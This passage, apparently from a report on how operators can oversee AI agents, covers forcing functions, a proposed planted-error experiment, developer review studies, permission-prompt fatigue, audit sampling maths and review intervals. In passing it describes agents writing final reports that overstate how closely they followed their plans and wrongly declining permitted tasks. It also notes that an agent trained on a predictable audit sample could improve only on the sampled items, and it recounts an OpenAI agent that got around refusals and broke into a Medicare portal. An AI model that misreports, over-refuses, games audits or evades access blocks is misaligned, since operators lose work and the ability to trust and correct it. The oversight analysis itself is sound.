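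One way to counter the reassurance is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think about a problem for themselves before or while they receive an AI system's help. *To Trust or to Think* found that such features can reduce over-reliance. In an activity report, the software could hide the agent's decision on two or three items until the manager has entered her own. This takes time, so it suits a few items a day rather than all 40. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest combining forcing functions with displays like theirs, which would be a sensible next experiment.

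### How far the evidence reaches

The studies differ from the charity's daily situation in similar ways. Except in part of the first web-agent study, the researchers chose the tasks, so participants had a written request to compare the results with, whereas the manager has only her standing instructions. Almost all participants attended a single session, and none used the same display every day for months, long enough to start skimming it.

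Errors were also far more common than an operator would tolerate. Half of the answers in the third web-agent study and two-thirds of the coding agent's first solutions were wrong. Participants who find errors that often have good reason to keep checking, whereas an operator whose agent makes one mistake in 50 items may check for days without finding any. Dissanayake and colleagues cite earlier research in which people monitored automation less when it was reliable, so the laboratory figures probably overstate how many errors such an operator would catch.

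In other respects the participants were at a disadvantage, because they didn't know the people or the history behind their tasks. The manager might notice at a glance that a letter addresses Mrs Okafor by the wrong name. Expertise mattered in the programming study, where beginners fixed 16.7% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same holds for the manager, she will review donor letters better than website code, however long she has used the agent.

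None of the studies gave people a declined-task log, so they don't show whether operators notice when an agent wrongly declines a task. None compared operators who had an independent, tamper-evident audit trail with operators who had none. Magentic-UI's screenshots came from the browser rather than the model, but participants saw them together with the agent's own account, so the results can't separate the effects of the two. An audit trail that the operator never opens doesn't improve calibration, though it can still be excellent evidence in a dispute.

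Finally, the studies concentrate on review after the fact or on single decisions. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and identified four kinds of oversight work: setting controls in advance, planning together with the agent, watching it live and reviewing its work afterwards. When an agent runs overnight, its operator can only set controls in advance and review the work afterwards. A fair test would have to let the operator change the agent's permissions in response to what she reads.

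### A field experiment

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) surveys ways to support human oversight, including measuring how well it works in practice. A field experiment could measure this for activity reports. Researchers could recruit 160 small organisations that already run an overnight agent on their email, calendar and website, and randomly assign them to four groups of 40.

| Group | What the operator receives |
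|---|---|
| Log only | Access to the action log, but no report |
| Agent's summary | A paragraph written by the agent each morning |
| Structured report | A report like the specimen, with times, totals and test results from software, and a declined-task log |
| Structured report with feedback | The same report, plus a weekly list of errors that came to light, including those the operator accepted |

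Operators in every group could open the action log. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of a fluent summary alone. The third group would show whether independent checks and a record of declines add anything. The fourth would show the effect of feedback apart from practice, since all four groups would practice the same amount.

For the first two weeks, everyone would have only the log, which gives a baseline for each operator. The reports would then run for ten weeks, and in each of those weeks the researchers would plant two errors. At 40 items a night and five nights a week, that is 1% of the work. They would need several kinds of error, because a report may help with some and not with others:

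- The report lists a reply as sent, but the agent only drafted it.
- The agent changes an internal page and doesn't mention it.
- The agent declines a request that its instructions allow.
- The agent sets a real enquiry aside as a newsletter.

The enquiries would come from invented supporters whose addresses the researchers control, so no real donor would receive a wrong letter. The researchers would correct anything the operator hadn't caught by 17:00. To measure false alarms, they would also plant some correct items that look odd, such as two receipts for a supporter who asked for two. Without these, a group that rejected everything unusual would appear to perform very well.

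The size of the groups follows from the smallest improvement worth detecting. Suppose operators catch 50% of planted errors with one kind of report and 65% with another. The number of errors needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

With *p*₁ = 0.50 and *p*₂ = 0.65, this gives about 166 planted errors per group. But results from the same operator aren't independent, because some operators are more careful than others. The usual correction multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of errors per operator and *ρ* measures how alike one operator's results are. With *m* = 20 and an assumed *ρ* of 0.2, the factor is 4.8, so each group needs about 800 planted errors, or 40 operators with 20 each. That is enough for one main comparison, but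 testing every pair of groups would take more.

Halfway through the ten weeks, the researchers would move all the planted errors into website edits without telling the operators. This is the usual way to test whether trust changes with the agent's reliability. If it does, operators should start checking edits more closely or withdraw the agent's permission to publish them.

The main outcome would be operators' sensitivity to errors. The researchers would also record how long operators spent on review, how long they took to catch each error, and every change they made to the agent's permissions. Once a week, the researchers would ask operators how confident they were in each of ten items, some of them wrong. A trust questionnaire would be useful mainly for checking whether reported trust rises when the other measures don't improve.

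If reports inform operators, those who receive them should catch more errors and feel less sure about items the agent got wrong than about items it got right. If the reports mainly reassure, operators' confidence and trust should rise while they catch the same number of errors or fewer. It is also quite possible that operators would catch the same share of errors in half the time, which would not improve calibration, though a busy office might reasonably still find the reports worthwhile.

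Operators would have to consent to planted errors, and knowing about them would make everyone more watchful than usual. This would inflate the catch rates in all four groups, but the groups could still be compared because they would all have the same warning. The researchers could reduce the problem by returning six months later, when operators have settled into their habits, and planting errors for another two weeks.

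## What makes delegated work reviewable in the time an operator has?

Nobody has run that experiment yet. The charity's manager has about half an hour each morning to review the night's work. She can't open all 40 items, so she has to decide which to check and what she can conclude about the rest. Software developers have worked with agents for longer than most offices have, so she can start with studies of how developers review agents' work.

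### How developers check an agent's work

The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed in July and August 2025 rarely watched their agents live. They mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there was little to watch. Reviewing the finished work was harder, because there was a lot of code and they hadn't written it. One developer wanted to change something as small as a font size and spent a good while just working out how the agent's code worked. To cope, the developers used four shortcuts:

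- They took the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passed tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and relied on noticing anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Dhanorkar and Passi consider these adaptations necessary because the systems produce too much to read. The first is risky for the manager, because agents that have abandoned their plan tend to write final reports as if they had kept closer to it.

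The second shortcut depends on the tests. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the designer wanted. That condition is hard to meet. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment all passed the supplied checks.

One developer took no shortcuts with code that other people's systems would depend on, reading and approving every line, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The study can't show how common each habit is, because it relied on what people said in interviews about their own work, and 12 of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

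Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four engineers use a coding agent to find a particular spreadsheet and copy its data into a new file. All four concentrated while planning the task with the agent. When it started producing code and long messages, two looked away from the screen, and a third made the remark that became the paper's title. At the end they checked the new spreadsheet but largely ignored the code. None could correctly say how many functions the code contained, and only two understood what the first function did.

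Four people and one task can't establish a general pattern, and a reviewer may not need to know how many functions a program has. But only the engineer who had noticed something wrong with the output examined the work more closely, which fits what other studies found.

Careful review also takes time. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to fixing the defects, so the figures don't show that participants who missed a defect would have caught it with five more minutes. In 23 of 71 cases, participants did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code.

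### When the work grows faster than the reviewers

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

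| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total amount of human review didn't fall. If the percentages and the growth in volume cover the same period, about 65 pull requests received a written comment at the end for every 39 that did at the start, while about 99 were reviewed by no person for every 11 at the start. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment.

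This had no obvious effect on quality. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that such measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also had an unusually large AI budget, so others may see smaller gains.

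Public software projects show similar gaps. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61.38% of them, though a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person and an AI together closed without an explicit review.

The operators most like the charity are those who run many agents at once. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied 224 organisations' AI projects and found that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. For pull requests from people who operated fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%. The agents can't explain the whole gap, because the rate for the same kind of contributor was only about 50% in early 2024, before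 agents were in use.

### Approving without reading

Software records that an operator approved a request, but not whether the operator read it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of the permission requests that appear while it works. Most of those requests are probably safe, so a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands.

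A better test is whether people refuse the requests they should. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to support replacing the prompts with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so people may be more careful with their own files. Boredom might also explain some of the decline over a session. Even so, the manager shouldn't count on noticing a bad request near the end of a long list.

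The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent asked them to approve. Some had probably changed their minds, but the rejection rate still suggests that people engage more with a few substantial decisions than with a stream of small ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that developers may train agents on the results of poor oversight, such as careless approvals, and so reinforce it.

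### Work that is easy to check

The studies point to five properties that determine how much review a task needs.

| Property | A task that has it | A task that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, separate units | Thanking donors, one letter each | Reorganising the whole shared drive |
| Success criteria set beforehand | Changing the opening hours to 10–4 on five pages | Making the homepage "more welcoming" |
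| A visible before and after | Correcting a phone number on the contact page | Adjusting the spam filter, which affects only future mail |
| Reversibility | Adding an entry to the manager's own calendar | Emailing 2,300 supporters |
| A check cheaper than redoing the work | Finding a hall for the gala | Summarising a 90-page funding report |

The developers in Dhanorkar and Passi's study split large jobs into pieces that they could test separately and that had few side effects. Splitting the work also saves time on corrections. When a developer asked an agent to fix one fault, it sometimes changed other things, and the developer had to review everything again. When each thank-you letter is a separate piece, the manager has to reread only the letter the agent got wrong. However, someone also has to check the letters as a set, because each can be correct while the set is wrong, for example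 if Mrs Okafor receives three on the same night.

Success criteria help only if the manager sets them before the work starts. If the agent decides what makes a homepage welcoming, it will probably judge that its own version is. For a vague task, she can ask the agent to propose criteria, such as "a photograph of volunteers and a link to upcoming events", and correct them before it changes anything. She then reads two lines instead of a page, and Anthropic's figures on plans suggest that she would read them properly.

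When an agent shows its work before and after a change, the operator only needs to look at what changed. Developers do this with tools that display the old and new code together. An operator can't tell whether a new spam filter is good by looking at it, but the agent can run the old and new filters on last month's mail and list the messages they treat differently.

What a review can achieve depends on whether the agent's action can be undone. If an operator finds a mistake in an email already sent to 2,300 supporters, she can only apologise and prevent the next one.

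The last property matters most for saving time. The agent may take hours to find a hall, but the manager can confirm the date, price and capacity with one phone call. With the funding report, she can quickly check each statement in the summary against the page it came from. But to find out whether the summary leaves out something important, she would have to read all 90 pages, which is the work she wanted to avoid.

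### A morning routine

For the night in the specimen report, the manager could review the work in four steps.

1. She checks every action that she can't undo or that would be expensive to get wrong. This includes all 19 replies to donors. If they use a text that she has already approved, she only needs to compare names and amounts with the list of gifts, which takes about 4 minutes. She reads any reply that the agent wrote freely.
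2. Software picks 5 of the other 12 completed items at random, and she checks each against the original record. At 2 minutes each, this takes 10 minutes.
3. Software picks 2 of the 4 declined items at random, and she reads the original requests. This takes another 4 minutes.
4. She skims the subject lines of the 14 messages that the agent set aside, which takes about a minute.

Including 5 minutes to read the report, the whole review takes 24 minutes. That excludes the time she needs to decide on pending items, which she would have to do even without an agent.

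Declined tasks need their own sample because a wrong decline leaves no bad letter or broken page that someone might notice. If the agent refuses a legitimate request for a receipt, the charity may hear nothing until the donor gives up on the charity.

Sampling the reversible work is reasonable only if most errors there do limited harm. Tang and colleagues found that 90.5% of the episodes in which developers objected to an agent's work took effort and reduced trust but caused no irreversible damage. The figure is rough, because the model's damage ratings matched those of human experts only 64% of the time. The remaining episodes, almost a tenth, may have been more serious, so the first step should never rely on sampling.

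### What a random sample can show

If a share *p* of the items is wrong and the manager checks *n* of them at random, the chance that she finds at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Each checked item has a 1 − *p* chance of being correct, so the chance that all *n* are correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one is incorrect is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Share of items wrong | 5 checks | 20 checks | 59 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
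|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 99% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 6% | 2,995 |

One morning's 5 checks will therefore usually miss a 5% error rate. They become useful when she adds them up. After 12 days she has made 60 checks, and if all were clean, she can calculate the highest error rate that is still plausible. The usual standard is the rate at which a clean run this long would happen only 5% of the time:

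(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, which gives *p* = 4.9%

For a quick estimate, she can divide 3 by the number of clean checks, so 60 clean checks give 5%. The true rate may be far lower, even zero. The result also doesn't mean there is a 95% chance the rate is below 5%, because that chance would depend on what she had reason to believe before she started.

If she finds one error among the 60, the highest plausible error rate rises to about 7.7%. She would need about 33 more clean checks to bring it back to 5%, which would take another seven days.

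The last row of the table shows that random checks offer little protection against rare disasters. If one action in a thousand would ruin the charity's relationship with a funder, 59 checks have a 6% chance of including one. She has to check every action of that kind or forbid them all.

### Assumptions behind the count

The formula holds only if the manager catches every error in the work she checks. In the web-agent experiment, participants caught only about half of the wrong answers. If she does no better, 60 clean checks rule out only error rates above about 10%. She can estimate what share of errors she catches by having a colleague plant a few.

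It also assumes that errors occur independently. An agent that misreads one instruction may get every website edit wrong in one night and then do well for a month. Checking 5 items on each of 12 days is more likely to include such a night than checking 60 items from a single day.

Finally, the error rate has to stay the same throughout. The 60 checks apply only to the model, instructions and tasks that produced those items. An updated model may make different mistakes, so she should start a new count after each update, perhaps with 10 checks a day for the first 6 days. If the supplier updates the model without telling her, she will wrongly keep adding to the old count unless she checks the model version in the log.

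A new kind of task restarts the count for the same reason. Suppose 50 of her 60 clean checks were calendar changes and 10 were website edits. For website edits, those 10 checks rule out only error rates above about 26%. If she then lets the agent prepare refunds, she has no clean checks for refunds, however well it manages the calendar.

### Who draws the sample

An agent that chooses the items for review could bias the sample without intending to deceive. If asked for five good examples of its work, it would pick items it had assessed as correct. Those could include mistakes it hadn't detected, but it would probably leave out the awkward cases, where mistakes are most common.

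The agent shouldn't be able to predict the sample either. If the manager always opened the first five entries, and the supplier trained or adjusted the agent according to what she found, the agent could improve only on those five. Her checks would keep finding no errors even though the rest of the work hadn't improved.

Ordinary software should therefore draw the items after the run has ended and the log has closed, so that the agent's actions can't depend on which items are drawn. It should draw from its own list, because the agent's report may omit some items. The manager shouldn't choose them by hand, since people tend to open whatever looks interesting or is at the top of the page. She can still look into anything suspicious, but should leave those items out of the count.

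If the agent never created an item for a message, the operator can't find that message by sampling the agent's items. She has to sample the messages themselves. Once a week, software could pick five at random from the mail server, and she could check what became of each one. Auditors do the same when they take a delivery note from the warehouse and look for it in the accounts.

### How often to review

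On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into an Australian government website with Medicare statistics, though nobody had asked it to. It had been refused some information, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it "found a way around those blocks" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the government called the impact relatively minor.

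Documents the government later released show how long the news took to travel. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates in Australian time.

| Date | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files | n/a |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | Up to 54 days |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the website | 29 days |
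| 11 September | The agency notices the email | About 36 hours |

OpenAI found the break-in during a review of past activity that it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The review covered billions of runs, so some delay is understandable. But it seems no routine check would have found the incident sooner. The government's systems had also missed it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted investigators to find out why.

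More frequent review would have shortened only the first delay, because the next 29 days passed after OpenAI knew. The email then went to an address for tips from the public, which the agency's staff were supposed to check daily. The charity should decide in advance whom to tell about a mistake that affects outsiders, and how soon. If the agent sends one donor's details to another, the manager should call both that morning.

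The refusals also made it possible to warn someone before the next scheduled review, because software can send an alert as soon as an agent is blocked and then reaches the same data by another route.

For faults that persist until someone notices, such as an error on a web page, a simple model gives a sensible interval. Suppose each review costs *k*, a new fault appears on average *λ* times a day, and each fault costs *c* for every day it lasts. With a review every *T* days, a fault lasts *T*/2 days on average, so the total cost per day is

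*k*/*T* + *λcT*/2

Frequent reviews make the first part large, and rare ones make the second part large. The total is lowest when the two are equal:

*T* = √(2*k*/*λc*)

If a review costs £6 of the manager's time and a fault appears every 30 days, a review is worth doing every 6 days when the fault costs the charity £10 a day, such as a wrong date on an old events page, and every day when it costs £360 a day, such as a broken donation form. The model assumes each review finds every fault, so the real intervals should be somewhat shorter.

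It doesn't suit mistakes that become permanent at a particular moment. If the bank can stop a payment until noon, the manager has to check it before noon, even if payments rarely go wrong. Standing permissions change slowly, so checking them once a month is probably enough.

### Does review cancel the time saved?

A sceptic could object that an agent whose work needs checking saves nothing. Whether that is true depends on a few quantities that the manager can estimate. The agent saves time if

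*Nm* > *R* + *Npc*

where *N* is the number of items it completes, *m* is the time each would take her by hand, *R* is the time she spends on review, *p* is the share of items that are wrong and *c* is the extra time that each error costs.

The agent completed 31 items. If each would have taken the operator 4 minutes, they would have taken her 124 minutes in total. Reviewing them takes 24 minutes, so she saves 100 minutes before accounting for errors. If each error takes up 20 minutes of her time, the agent saves her time as long as fewer than 100/(31 × 20), or about 16%, of its items are wrong. At an error rate of 5%, she saves a little over an hour a day.

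The operator could check every item and still save time if the checks were quick. At 2 minutes for each of the 31 completed items and the 4 declines, plus 6 minutes for the report and the subject lines, the review would take 76 minutes and leave 48 to cover errors. If each check took as long as the work, she would lose time even with an agent that made no errors.

The sceptic has a stronger case when errors take up a lot of time. If each one takes up two hours, the agent saves time only while fewer than about 2.7% of its items are wrong. Her 60 clean checks rule out only error rates above 5%, so they can't show that the agent saves time. She would need about 110 clean checks, which would take 22 days at 5 a day.

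The calculation leaves out some benefits, such as donors getting an answer overnight, and some drawbacks, such as the agent's fees and the loss of practice among staff who used to do the work. It is also more useful when done separately for each type of task than for the agent as a whole. The charity might save an hour a day on thank-you letters but lose half an hour of that on summaries of funding reports. In that case, the manager should keep the agent for the letters and read the funding reports herself.
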